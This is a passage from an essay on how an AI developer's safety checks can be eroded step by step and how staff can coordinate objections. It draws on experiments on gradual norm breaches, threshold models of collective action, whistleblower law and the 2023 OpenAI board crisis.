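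People who see several changes together may still judge them one by one. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes how Turkish democrats split over the 2010 referendum, which put 26 constitutional amendments to a single vote. Most were uncontroversial, such as collective bargaining for civil servants, but a few opened the way to packing the courts. Some democrats assessed the amendments individually, decided the good ones outweighed the bad, and adopted the motto "Insufficient but Yes". Others considered them alongside the government's earlier appointments and rhetoric, and saw a threat. Calder's reviewers could make the first group's mistake if they only counted good changes against bad ones, because no number of sensible changes to the expenses policy would compensate for a board that cannot see safety reports.

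Some Turkish voters saw the threat but voted yes because they thought a defeat would make the government more authoritarian. A review can't remove that kind of fear, but it can make objecting more ordinary by giving insiders a regular occasion to say that the changes have gone too far, without having to declare an emergency.

An annual review might also start too late. Calder's chief executive takes five steps in two years, and after step 2 reviewers can no longer see the safety reports. The rules could require a review every year and after any two changes to the checks, and they could guarantee reviewers the information the board had at the start.

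### When leaders revise the limits

A chief executive can weaken limits and reviews gradually, like any other check. He might add an exception for emergencies and later broaden the definition of an emergency. He might have the review compare the current rules with last year's instead of the founding ones, which would hide all earlier changes. Anthropic's exception for the conduct of rivals grew over three versions of its safety policy, and the company had some good reasons for the changes.

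Calder could delay each revision for six months and require the approval of a body that the chief executive doesn't appoint. Forbidding all revision would be a mistake, since founders can't foresee what later AI systems will do. A leader who wants a better rule loses little by waiting, but the delay gives little opening to one who wants to get a particular model past a threshold, because the rule would change only after the release. In an emergency, the board could grant a single exception that expired on a fixed date.

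Each revision should also count as a step in the next cumulative review, which should show the original text beside the new one. The chief executive could still propose to shorten the delay or choose the reviewers himself, but he would have to justify controlling the people who judge him, and a leak or a slow safety test would not justify that.

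## Do people accept in steps what they would refuse at once?

A review comparing Calder's current rules with its founding ones is useful only if insiders would refuse as a package the changes they accept one at a time, which is the central claim about incremental erosion. This is hard to settle from history, because no company or country takes both routes. Turkish voters, for instance, approved the 26 amendments of 2010 in a single vote, but they might also have approved them one by one.

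In an experiment, Yeung showed the same breaches in different orders to similar groups of American voters. The order changed how soon people turned against a politician, but not how many eventually did.

### Six breaches by one governor

In January 2024, Yeung asked 4,234 Americans to imagine a governor of their own state who shared their party and their views on school funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. Independents got a governor from a randomly chosen party. In the story, the governor then took six actions, three months apart. After each one, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor early in a recall election. They could change their minds as they watched a single politician in office, unlike people who choose once between two candidates.

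Three of the four groups read about the same six breaches of democratic rules. A separate survey of 1,568 people had rated how much each breach harmed democracy. From mildest to worst, the governor:

1. barred election officials from taking money from non-partisan organisations that help run elections
2. supervised police investigations of politicians and their associates
3. banned rallies in the state capital by extremists from the other party
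4. ruled by executive order when the other party's legislators did not pass the governor's bills
5. signed a redistricting plan that gave the governor's party extra seats despite a decline in the polls
6. proposed to abolish the bipartisan election commission

One group saw the breaches in this order, from least to most severe, and another saw them in reverse. A third saw them in a mixed order, starting with the executive orders and ending with the ban on outside money. The fourth group read about six actions that were controversial but broke no democratic rule, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the budget.

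### When people turned against the governor

The mildest breach led 30% of respondents to vote for recall straight away, and the worst led 52% to do so. After two breaches, 46% of the people who saw the breaches get worse had voted for recall at least once, compared with 68% of those who saw them get milder.

Yeung also estimated that, in any given period, people who had not yet voted for recall were 32% more likely to do so if severity was falling than if it was rising. That figure is an average, and the gap varied widely over time, since the people who saw severity fall objected much sooner and the others caught up later. By the end, only 18% to 19% of respondents who saw breaches had never voted for recall, whatever the order of the breaches, compared with 40% of those who saw none.

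About four in five people who saw breaches turned against a governor from their own side at some point, but so did 60% of those who saw none. The difference of about 21 percentage points is a better measure of how much the breaches mattered than the four-in-five figure, which makes these people look far more demanding than the voters in Graham and Svolik's experiment. Respondents answered six questions, so a wavering or careless person had six chances to say yes. Someone who picked the wrong answer one time in twenty would have a 26% chance of doing so at least once.

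The comparison with the mixed order bears most directly on incremental erosion. If people grow used to breaches that get slowly worse, the rising series should lead to fewer votes for recall than the mixed one. It should also do so simply because it opened with the mildest breach, while the mixed series opened with one from the middle of the list. Yet the two results were close. In any given period, people who saw severity rise were 4.4% less likely to vote for recall than people who saw the mixed order, with a 95% interval from 13% less likely to 5% more likely.

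Yeung suggests two reasons why governors who began with the worst breach lost support soonest. A shocking start may colour how people see everything that follows. Or people may add up the breaches until the total is more than they will bear, which happens sooner when the worst comes first. The second explanation fits somewhat better, because these governors ended with the same share of loyal supporters as the others, and a lasting bad impression should have left them with fewer. People showed little sign of relief when later breaches were milder, but the governor never reversed a breach, whereas a leader who retreats would.

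The six breaches did not differ much in severity. Respondents in the earlier survey had rated the mildest at 50 and the worst at 68 on a scale from 0 to 100. A series that ran from a trivial change to an outright seizure of power might show a larger effect of order.

Strong party feeling also explained little of the loyalty. People whose feelings towards the two parties were one standard deviation further apart were only two to five percentage points more likely to stick with the governor throughout.

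### People who wait before objecting

Of the 497 people who did not vote for recall after the worst breach, 164 voted for it after the next one. An experiment with a single choice would have counted all 497 as tolerant. Yeung argues that some people reasonably hold back until they know more about a politician's intentions. Similarly, an insider at Calder might need to see three or four ambiguous steps before her suspicion justified the risk of objecting.

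Real electorates sometimes object late as well. Polish voters re-elected President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the Law and Justice government, in 2020, then voted that party out of power in 2023 with record turnout. Turkish voters rejected the governing party in Istanbul's 2019 mayoral election but failed to unseat Erdoğan in a later presidential election. Many things besides democratic rules affected these elections, but they illustrate how waiting lets voters learn more about a government while also giving it more time to make itself hard to remove.

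### What the recall votes leave out

No group in Yeung's experiment saw all six breaches at once, so it did not test the central claim directly. But when the breaches came one by one, 81% to 82% of people eventually voted for recall. The strong form of the claim is that people permanently accept in steps what they would refuse as a package. For that to be true, more than 82% would have to refuse the package, which leaves little room for a large effect.

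There is much more room for an effect on when people object. The worst breach alone led 52% to vote for recall, so a majority would probably have immediately refused the package that contained it. In the rising series, the share of respondents who had objected at least once did not reach half until the third breach.

In the experiment this delay did not help the governor, because the recall vote worked as well after the sixth breach as after the first. Incremental erosion is dangerous mainly when the steps weaken the means of stopping later ones. Suppose that the first two breaches had also raised the share of votes needed for a recall from a half to five sixths. A governor whose breaches grew worse would survive the early votes, with 30% and 46% against. After that, even if everyone who ever turned against the governor voted together, they would make up at most 82% of the vote, just short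 of the 83% required. A governor who began with the worst breach would lose the first vote, with 52% against.

Step 5 at Calder, which lets a single director block the chief executive's dismissal, is a change of this kind. If the directors take until then to decide, they can dismiss him only if every one of them agrees, even though they would all have refused the package two years earlier.

Respondents also risked nothing by objecting. They answered in private, could not lose their jobs over their answers and did not learn who would replace the governor. In the earlier example of ten small steps, dividing a change helped the leaders only because each objection did the objector the same harm, however small the step. Respondents in the experiment faced no such harm, so its results neither support nor undermine that part of the argument.

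Real recalls show how much it matters whether holding a vote takes effort. Somebody has to organise a campaign and persuade strangers to sign a petition before anyone can vote. Californians have tried to recall their governor 55 times since 1913, according to Yeung, and succeeded once.

Two other features of the experiment made erosion easier to resist than it would be at work. The actions were described as three months apart, but respondents read about them only a minute or so apart, so they still remembered the earlier breaches. They also read neutral descriptions without the governor's reasons, whereas Calder's staff hear about each change from the person who wants it.

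### Watchdogs and jars of coins

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, compared gradual change with sudden change. Participants had to approve or reject somebody else's figures, a job much like a safety committee's.

The 76 participants in Gino and Bazerman's main study looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money the jar held. To approve an estimate, a participant had to sign a statement that she honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. She earned 4% of each estimate she approved and nothing for those she rejected. The computer checked one decision in ten, and she lost $5 if it found that she had approved an estimate that was off by more than 10%. The researchers designed these payments to resemble the position of an auditor, who gains by pleasing the client but suffers if somebody uncovers a serious misstatement.

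The jar always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same time. Both groups then judged identical estimates of about $14 for six rounds. The group that saw the gradual rise approved 52% of these, compared with 24% for the group that saw the sudden jump.

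Greed alone would not explain much approval in either group. A participant who approved a $14 estimate knowing it was false could expect to receive 56 cents, but a one in ten chance of losing $5 reduced the expected gain to 6 cents.

In a follow-up with 74 people, Gino and Bazerman stopped the approvals after twelve rounds and paid participants to value the jars accurately themselves. Those who had seen a gradual rise put the contents at $11.14 on average, and the others at $10.23. The first group's sense of what the jars held had apparently drifted upward, though not as far as $14.

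This drift may have nothing to do with ethics. People in the sudden-jump group had just seen ten photographs with their correct values, so they had learned what $10 in pennies looks like. The others saw only a few accurate estimates, and by the fourth round the estimates they saw were already off by more than the permitted 10%. They may have approved more false figures simply because they had less practice at recognising true ones. Similarly, a new employee at Calder who has never seen the safety committee veto anything would have no working check to compare with the present one.

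### The failed replication

In February 2025 Bazerman withdrew support for the paper, which would be the best evidence that gradual change makes overseers more lenient if its results were reliable. "I have lost faith in the paper's claims," Bazerman wrote in a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website about the origins of data in papers that Gino wrote with others. Bazerman had taken part in a direct replication of one of the paper's studies and reported that it did not confirm the original result.

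FORRT's catalogue of attempts to replicate findings from the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* lists one failed replication of the paper and no successful ones. FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s* includes Fong and colleagues' 2025 replication of the main study, which is probably the project Bazerman joined.

The data also warrant caution. Other researchers have accused Gino of falsifying data in several other papers, which Gino denies. According to Many Co-Authors, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the 2009 paper, including two later ones that tested whether people fail to notice gradual misconduct. Bazerman never had access to the raw data and lacks the data needed to reproduce the published results. The two later studies therefore can't independently support the main one.

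Even at face value, the original estimate of the effect was imprecise, because each group had only 38 people. On average, those who had seen a gradual rise approved 3.11 of the last six estimates and the others approved 1.45, a difference of 1.66. The standard deviations in the paper imply a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.5, so the true effect could have been anywhere from half to one and a half times the reported one.

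After the failed replication, the original paper is no longer good evidence that insiders stop noticing erosion when it is slow. Gradual change may still affect people who oversee others. The effect might be smaller than the paper suggested, or might appear with safety reports but not with pennies.

### Cheating by degrees

Other laboratory studies test whether gradual change leads people to commit misconduct themselves. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and three colleagues, not including Gino, argue that small offences prepare people for larger ones through moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards do not apply. According to a summary by PRSB, a public body in Victoria, Australia, participants in their four experiments cheated more when the stakes were small and the misdeed was easy to excuse. They also cheated more when temptation grew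 gradually than when it appeared suddenly.

PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) reports that, in four studies by Nils Köbis and colleagues, people were more likely to bribe when the opportunity came suddenly than when they reached it gradually. People may therefore sometimes turn to corruption abruptly rather than in steps.

Both results can be right, because a gradual route has two opposing effects. It makes each act easier to excuse, since each is only slightly worse than the last. But it also requires a person to decide to do wrong several times, and she can stop each time, whereas someone who gets one large opportunity has to excuse herself only once. Which effect is stronger may depend on the offence. A slightly inflated score is easy to explain away, but a person may recognize even a small bribe as wrong.

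*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) adds six experiments in which repeated dishonest acts could lead people to cheat continuously. People made this shift more easily when the change was gradual, when the rewards served their own interest, or when they felt unfairly treated over money. Drawing attention to the self-interest behind an action made the shift harder. Calder could therefore have each director state the value of her shares before a vote on a safety rule, although the experiments did not involve boards.

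All of this research concerns people's own misconduct, which is different from tolerating someone else's. A person who cheats gets the money and has to live with having taken it, so she has a strong motive to find an excuse. An engineer who reads that the safety reports have a new distribution list has done nothing that needs excusing, and she may not care about the change or notice it.

Some insiders fall between these positions. A director who votes for step 1 has helped remove the safety committee's veto. If she later decides that step 2 is wrong, she may have to admit that step 1 was wrong too, and it is more comfortable to approve both. An engineer who releases a model under an unjustified waiver faces a similar problem. The cheating experiments are therefore more relevant to the people who approve and carry out each change than to colleagues who only hear about it. If the experiments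 apply at all, a chief executive could gain allies for the later steps by getting as many people as possible to sign off on the early ones.

### More steps give more chances to refuse

The bribery studies suggest that dividing a change into steps doesn't always help leaders, because people must accept each step separately. Suppose Calder's five changes would have a 50% chance of getting through as a package, and that the chances of the separate steps are independent. If each step has a 90% chance, all five get through 59% of the time, so the leaders gain by dividing them. If each has an 85% chance, all five get through only 44% of the time. The break-even point is about 87% per step.

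However, leaders usually keep what they have already gained when somebody refuses a later step. Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being accepted, and the chief executive gives up at the first refusal. He gets all five changes only a third of the time, but he gets 2.7 on average. If he proposed all five as a package with a 50% chance of being accepted, he would average 2.5. If he instead keeps proposing the remaining steps after a refusal, his average rises to four.

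Yeung's results are therefore less comforting for a company than for voters. A late recall still removes the governor and may let a successor undo the breaches, but a late refusal at Calder may stop only the latest change.

The evidence therefore best supports a modest version of the central claim. People object later when breaches start small, and the delay can be decisive if the early steps weaken the checks that objectors will need. There is much less support for the stronger version, that people get used to erosion and end up content with an arrangement they would once have rejected. A rising series of breaches protected Yeung's governor hardly better than a mixed one, and the study of overseers that seemed to support the stronger version failed to replicate.

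The burden of objecting could still produce the same outcome. As in the example of ten steps, if that burden is the same for every objection, an insider may let every change pass while privately rejecting each one. Whether real insiders behave this way is an open question.

### An experiment with all five changes at once

A better test would add three things that Yeung's design lacks: a package of changes presented all at once, something to lose by objecting, and checks that can be weakened. Researchers could recruit employees of technology companies, preferably ones who own shares in their employer, and ask them to act as staff of Calder for five weeks. One group would see all five changes in the first week. A second would see one change a week, with the chief executive's reasons. A third would also see one change a week, but each announcement would show the founding rules beside the new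 ones.

Each participant would earn $40 at the end if Calder had no safety failure, and nothing if it did. Every check that Calder lost would add ten percentage points to the chance of failure. Participants would know that lost checks made a failure more likely, but would have to judge from the rules how much more likely. An objection would have a 20% chance of cancelling the change, or the whole package if the changes were proposed all at once.

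Each check would then be worth $4 to a participant, and all five would be worth $20. Objecting to the package would gain her $4 on average, and objecting to one step would gain her 80 cents. Within each group, the researchers would vary the price of an objection:

| Price of objecting | Package (expected gain $4.00) | One step (expected gain $0.80) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Worth objecting | Worth objecting |
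| $2 each time | Worth objecting | Not worth objecting |
| $2 for the package, 40 cents for a step | Worth objecting | Worth objecting |

People who see the changes separately get five chances to object, so counting everyone who ever objects would make them look more vigilant than people who see the changes all at once. This may have happened in the recall experiment. The researchers should instead count the checks that objections save. Someone who objects to everything saves one check on average either way, because a 20% chance of saving all five gives the same average as five separate 20% chances of saving one.

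After the fifth week, the people who had seen the changes one at a time would say whether they would accept the whole package if Calder proposed it that day. Their answers would help distinguish between explanations that otherwise look alike.

| If steps work because | When objecting is free | When each objection costs $2 | Later verdict on the package |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People grow used to the changes | Steps save fewer checks | Steps save fewer checks | More lenient than that of people who saw it at once |
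| People judge each change afresh and never add them up | Steps save fewer checks | Steps save fewer checks | As strict |
| Each objection has a fixed price | No difference | Steps save fewer checks | As strict |

Showing people the founding rules each week should help those who fail to add up the changes. It should do little for those who already keep track but find the personal consequences of objecting too severe. If it made no difference to anyone, Calder would do better to work on protecting objectors than on cumulative reviews.

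A tenth group would test what happens when the checks weaken. Its members would see one change a week and pay $2 for each objection, but an objection's chance of success would start at 60% and fall by 15 points after every change that went through. Objecting to the first change would gain them $2.40 on average, more than the $2 cost. After one change had gone through, the gain would fall to $1.80, so anyone who waited a week to learn more about the chief executive would find that objecting was no longer worth the cost.

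Each group would need about 390 participants, ten times as many as Gino and Bazerman had, to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% of people accepting the package. Three ways of presenting the changes, each at three prices, make nine groups. The tenth group brings the total to about 3,900 people, slightly fewer than in the recall experiment.

Losing $2 is far less serious than losing a career, and people who have worked at an invented company for five weeks feel little loyalty to its founder. A real AI developer could supply some of the missing evidence at almost no cost. It could ask a random half of its staff about each rule change as it happened, and the other half about all of the year's changes together. Someone other than the chief executive would have to collect the answers anonymously. The answers would show whether the staff approved of the changes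 as a whole, but not who was prepared to object openly.

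## Why private doubts do not become joint objection

The new rules could last for years even if most of Calder's staff privately disliked them. The chief executive can easily overrule one objector or move her to another team, but forty objectors could halt the company's work. Many people will therefore object only if they expect enough colleagues to join them.

In the example of ten small steps, an insider stayed silent because objecting to one step would gain her 0.16 and lose her 1. Suppose everyone who objects shares that loss equally, because the chief executive can't punish each member of a group as harshly as a lone objector. She will then join once six others have objected, because her share of the loss would be about 0.14, less than the 0.16 she would gain.

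| Proposal | Expected gain from objecting | Colleagues who must object before her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One large step | 1.6 | 0 |
| One of two equal steps | 0.8 | 1 |
| One of ten equal steps | 0.16 | 6 |

If everyone at Calder is like her, the whole staff would object to the change if it were proposed all at once, and each person would do so even if nobody else did. When the change is divided into ten steps, nobody objects to any of them, because each person is waiting for six others to object first.

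### Agreeing on which act is the breach

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the restraint of rulers as a coordination problem. A ruler can survive the anger of one group, but not of everyone at once. He respects a limit only if he expects people to resist together when he crosses it, which requires them to agree on what counts as crossing it.

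*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) turned this theory into a laboratory game with one leader and two other players. If the leader successfully robs a player, she loses 6 units and he gains 3, because half of what he takes is destroyed. He fails only if both players challenge him, and a challenge is costly whether or not it works. He can also rob just one player and give the other 1 of his 3 units. The player who benefits then has no financial reason to join a challenge, and the victim, who knows this, gives in too.

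Some of Calder's steps also benefit insiders. When the safety committee loses its veto in step 1, the product team can release its work six weeks sooner. The change itself rewards the people whose support the committee would need, so the chief executive doesn't have to bribe them.

Weakening checks in small steps makes joint objection harder, even when nobody benefits from the erosion. A researcher might draw the line at step 2, an engineer at step 3 and a director at step 5. If each objects only when the leaders reach their own line, the chief executive never faces more than one of them at a time, although all three oppose where the company is going.

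Weingast applies the theory to England's Glorious Revolution. The Crown had moved against the Whigs with the support of their rivals, the Tories. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties joined to remove him. The settlement that followed listed acts no monarch could commit, so that both parties would recognise the next breach.

Constitutions often come out of crises like this one, as *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) discusses. A company can write its limits down earlier, while relations are still good. An insider could then use the same written limit to judge her leader's motives and to predict when her colleagues are likely to object.

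Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply similar reasoning to government administrators, whom a leader needs to carry out his orders, much as a company's leader needs its staff. If everyone knows what the law forbids, and knows that everyone else knows it, an administrator who receives an unlawful order can better predict whether her colleagues will refuse. Publicising the law can therefore restrain a government even if administrators learn nothing new about right and wrong.

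Clear limits have a drawback, because leaders learn exactly how far they can go without provoking anyone. If Calder's rules forbid only removing the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, staff may treat everything short of that as permitted.

### Hiding doubts and misreading colleagues

People who hide their doubts sometimes also voice support for what they doubt. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes preference falsification, in which people publicly express a view they don't hold because they expect others to punish them for their real one. This misleads others about what they think. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody, since few citizens could tell how many others privately opposed their governments until crowds began to form.

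Suppose Calder's chief executive announces step 2 at a meeting of sixty people, several managers praise it, and nobody asks a question. An engineer with doubts sees fifty-nine colleagues who seem content. If forty of them share her doubts, they are also mistaking their colleagues' silence for contentment, partly because she is silent too.

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance when members of a group misjudge what the others privately think. In a 2005 study, James Westphal and Michael Bednar found that outside directors of American companies tended to underestimate how far their fellow directors shared their worries about the company's strategy. They were then less likely to raise those worries at board meetings, and companies doing badly were more likely to keep the same strategy. So even a small group of experienced people who meet regularly and have formal power can misread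 one another.

This is another explanation for why board directors rarely dissent openly, alongside their dependence on the chief executive and what they could lose by objecting. However, directors would also be expected to stay silent if they really agreed.

### A hundred thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, shows why inferring people's opinions from what a group does is risky. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will, so an insider who waits for six colleagues to object has a threshold of six. Granovetter's main example is riots, but he also applies the model to strikes, and expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

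Suppose Calder has 100 employees and their thresholds for objecting to step 2 run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 objects without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees that objection and joins. That makes two objections, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well, and so on until all 100 have objected.

If somebody with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first employee still objects, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to object, so the protest stops at one. The two workforces have almost identical opinions. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing one such crowd as a mob of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

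More generally, if r is the share of people who have already acted and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r, then F(r) is also the share who will have acted after the next round. The process stops when F(r) equals r.

The result can be just as sensitive when thresholds follow a bell curve. With an average threshold of 25, the formula gives about 4 objectors out of 100 when the standard deviation is 12, and nearly 100 when it is 13. The slightly wider curve has a few more people with low thresholds, and their objections are enough to bring in the rest.

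In the model, people can see who has already acted. At Calder, colleagues don't hear about an objection made in a manager's office, so they can't count it. Step 4, which sends objections to managers and lawyers, could therefore prevent a protest even if it left everyone's opinions and courage unchanged.

### When the most willing people leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and those who remain complain less. Hirschman noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their critics to go into exile. An AI developer's leaders may not need to encourage critics to leave, since competitors are eager to hire their staff.

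In the example of 100 employees, the damage depends on which employee leaves. Suppose one quietly leaves for another job and her replacement has a threshold one higher than hers.

| Threshold of the employee who leaves | Employees who then object |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody leaves | 100 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 |

The departure of one bold employee can be enough to stop a whole protest, while a cautious employee's departure makes little difference. Leaders benefit from this without planning it, since they may sincerely regret losing a good engineer and still find next year's changes easier to make. Dismissals, such as OpenAI's of three researchers in October 2026, can have the same effect.

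A public resignation can have the opposite effect. Suppose the employee with threshold 1 explains that she is leaving because of step 2, and her colleagues count this as an objection. With the objection from the person with threshold 0, that makes two, so the two people with threshold 2 join. The protest then spreads to everyone, as it would have if she had stayed and objected.

For decades, emigration from East Germany removed many of the people most likely to oppose the government. But in 1989 so many people left, so visibly, that those who stayed could see how widespread the discontent was, and many of them joined the protests. Hirschman concluded in a 1993 essay that leaving and protesting had reinforced each other that year.

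A resignation can only work this way if colleagues learn the reason for it. A departing employee may keep quiet about the reason because they signed an agreement not to criticise the company, or because they want to leave on good terms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign such an agreement.

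Even a public resignation may count for less than an objection from someone who stays. Colleagues learn that the person who resigned thought the step was wrong, but not that they can say so and keep their jobs. Suppose the five boldest employees, with thresholds 0 to 4, all resign publicly, and Calder replaces them with people who would never object. If colleagues count each resignation as a full objection, the total is five, and the other 95 object one after another. If they count each as half an objection, the total is only 2.5, and none of them does.

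An insider who is ready to leave can do more by objecting first and resigning only if the leaders refuse to listen. Hirschman pointed out that a credible threat to leave makes a complaint more effective. The leaders then have a reason to respond, and her colleagues hear her argument, before she leaves.

### Ways to find out who would join

Talking can help even when nobody is bound by what they say. In a one-round version of the game, Cason and Mui found that leaders robbed nobody in 7% of cases when the other players couldn't communicate, and in 25% to 37% of cases, depending on the form of communication, when those players could tell each other whether they intended to resist.

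In the repeated version, leaders took revenge on players who had helped a victim, and they still robbed one player to benefit the other at least half the time. But when the experimenters hid from the leader which player had resisted, beneficiaries became significantly more willing to help victims. Players also coordinated their resistance better through messages about their intentions than through the record of their past actions. A company has far more people than these games, and they have more to lose, but the results support using tools that hide names from leaders and let staff tell one another what they intend to do.

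A confidential staff poll is the simplest such tool. Calder could ask employees whether they approve of a rule change and whether they would object openly if fifty colleagues did the same. Someone outside management would have to run the poll, publish the results to everyone at once, and combine the answers from small teams so that nobody could trace them to two or three people.

Corrections of this kind have changed behaviour elsewhere. In Saudi Arabia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Men who learned the true figure were more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Joining a protest against an employer is riskier than signing up for such a service, so a poll alone may not be enough. A poll might also show that most staff approve of the change,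 and doubters would then have to persuade colleagues before they could organise them.

A conditional petition also lowers the risk. An independent person holds the signatures and publishes the names only if, say, 30 people sign. If fewer do, the leaders never learn who signed. In the workforce where the protest stopped at one, exactly 30 people have thresholds of 29 or less, so each of them is willing to sign as long as 29 others do. They all sign, and once their names are published together, the person with threshold 30 joins, followed by everyone else.

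A petition can help when there is a gap between people's thresholds for objecting, but not when too few people are willing to object. If the five boldest employees had left and been replaced by people who would never object, only 25 of the required 30 would sign, and the names would stay secret. Lowering the required number would not help, because fewer people would then be willing to sign, and the petition would still fall five short.

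The petition's organizer must choose the number carefully, because the signatories may be few enough to punish if it is too low, and the petition may fail despite having many supporters if it is too high. The text matters too. Each person can imagine a different breach when a petition opposes "the erosion of safety", but if it asks for the return of the committee's veto, the chief executive knows exactly what would satisfy the signatories.

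A direct line from staff to the board can succeed with a single message, because the directors already have the power to act and may lack only the facts. It could also help objectors find one another if the person who runs it told each of them how many colleagues had raised the same concern. But the line is useful only while the board can still overrule the chief executive. Calder's board could not do that after step 5, even if a message informed all seven directors.

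### What whistleblower law covers

Legal protection can make objecting less risky. But whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts or serious dangers, and the steps in incremental erosion are often lawful and do no harm at first.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. Staff may report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with the right authority inside the company.

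*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, by Winshell (2025), reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is still unclear which employees count as responsible for the relevant risks, and contractors do not count. But every employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself.

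That second protection covers some internal checks. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance, and must comply with it. If Calder were large enough and its framework gave the safety committee a veto, a chief executive who ignored the veto would break the law, and the law would protect an employee who reported it. If the company instead removed the veto and published the new framework with a justification within 30 days, it would have done what SB 53 requires. The law therefore generally doesn't protect people who object to the lawful removal of a check.

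The duty to publish still helps objectors because all of Calder's staff would learn about the change and its official reason at about the same time. This gives them the kind of common signal that Weingast's theory requires. But the duty covers only material changes to the safety framework, so a new distribution list for reports or a new voting rule for the board might never be published.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let safety staff report anonymously and to update them every month. Developers must share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. This would partly undo steps 2 and 4 at Calder, because reports about catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53 would again reach the directors. A report saying only that the committee had lost its veto would not fall into either category.

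LawAI warns that an employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes her report in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. It also considers the $10,000 fine for retaliation far too small to deter a large company. An employee can also sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished her anyway.

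Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting tool. The directive covers contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members. Its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. An employee could therefore argue that a series of lawful changes had left her company unable to assess and reduce the risks of its most capable models, which the Act requires it to do. A court might not agree, and protection depends on the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco may gain little.

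The main federal proposal in the United States is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal because it covers any substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. It listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026. That month, the sponsors offered nearly identical terms, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

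This standard would cover an engineer who reports that a waiver has released a dangerous model, but probably not one who objects to the rule that made the waiver possible, because she can't yet name a specific danger.

| Law or bill | Reports of danger | Reports of illegality | Objections to lawfully weakening a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Safety staff, catastrophic risks only | All employees | No, unless the change itself creates such a danger |
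| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Only if the danger involves a breach | Yes | Perhaps, if the change defeats the purpose of a rule |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Any substantial and specific danger | Yes | No, unless the change itself creates such a danger |

Other bills could change the last column indirectly by making some checks compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would let a federal agency require developers to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Weakening oversight that the agency had required would then be illegal, and an employee in California could report it under existing law. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

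Even good whistleblower protection may do little to help insiders object together, because the confidentiality that protects the person reporting also keeps colleagues from learning that anyone has objected. California exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law, although the attorney general must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. AIWI, which supports the federal bill, wants it to also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

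American labour law protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, and a court might not regard a safety committee's veto over releases as a working condition.

Calder could fill this gap itself by promising in every employment contract not to punish anyone who objects, alone or with others, to the weakening of a check in the founding rules. An employee would then need to show only that the rule had changed, not that the change was illegal or dangerous. Every contract would list the same checks, so each employee would know which changes her colleagues were free to oppose.

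## What laboratory staff accepted and resisted, 2023 to 2026

The largest joint objection by staff at a single AI developer was against a check, rather than in defense of one. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed the president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board. Altman and Brockman were the other two directors. The four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

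By Monday, employees were signing a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 had signed that morning, more than 700 by the evening, and eventually 747 of about 770. The signers included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

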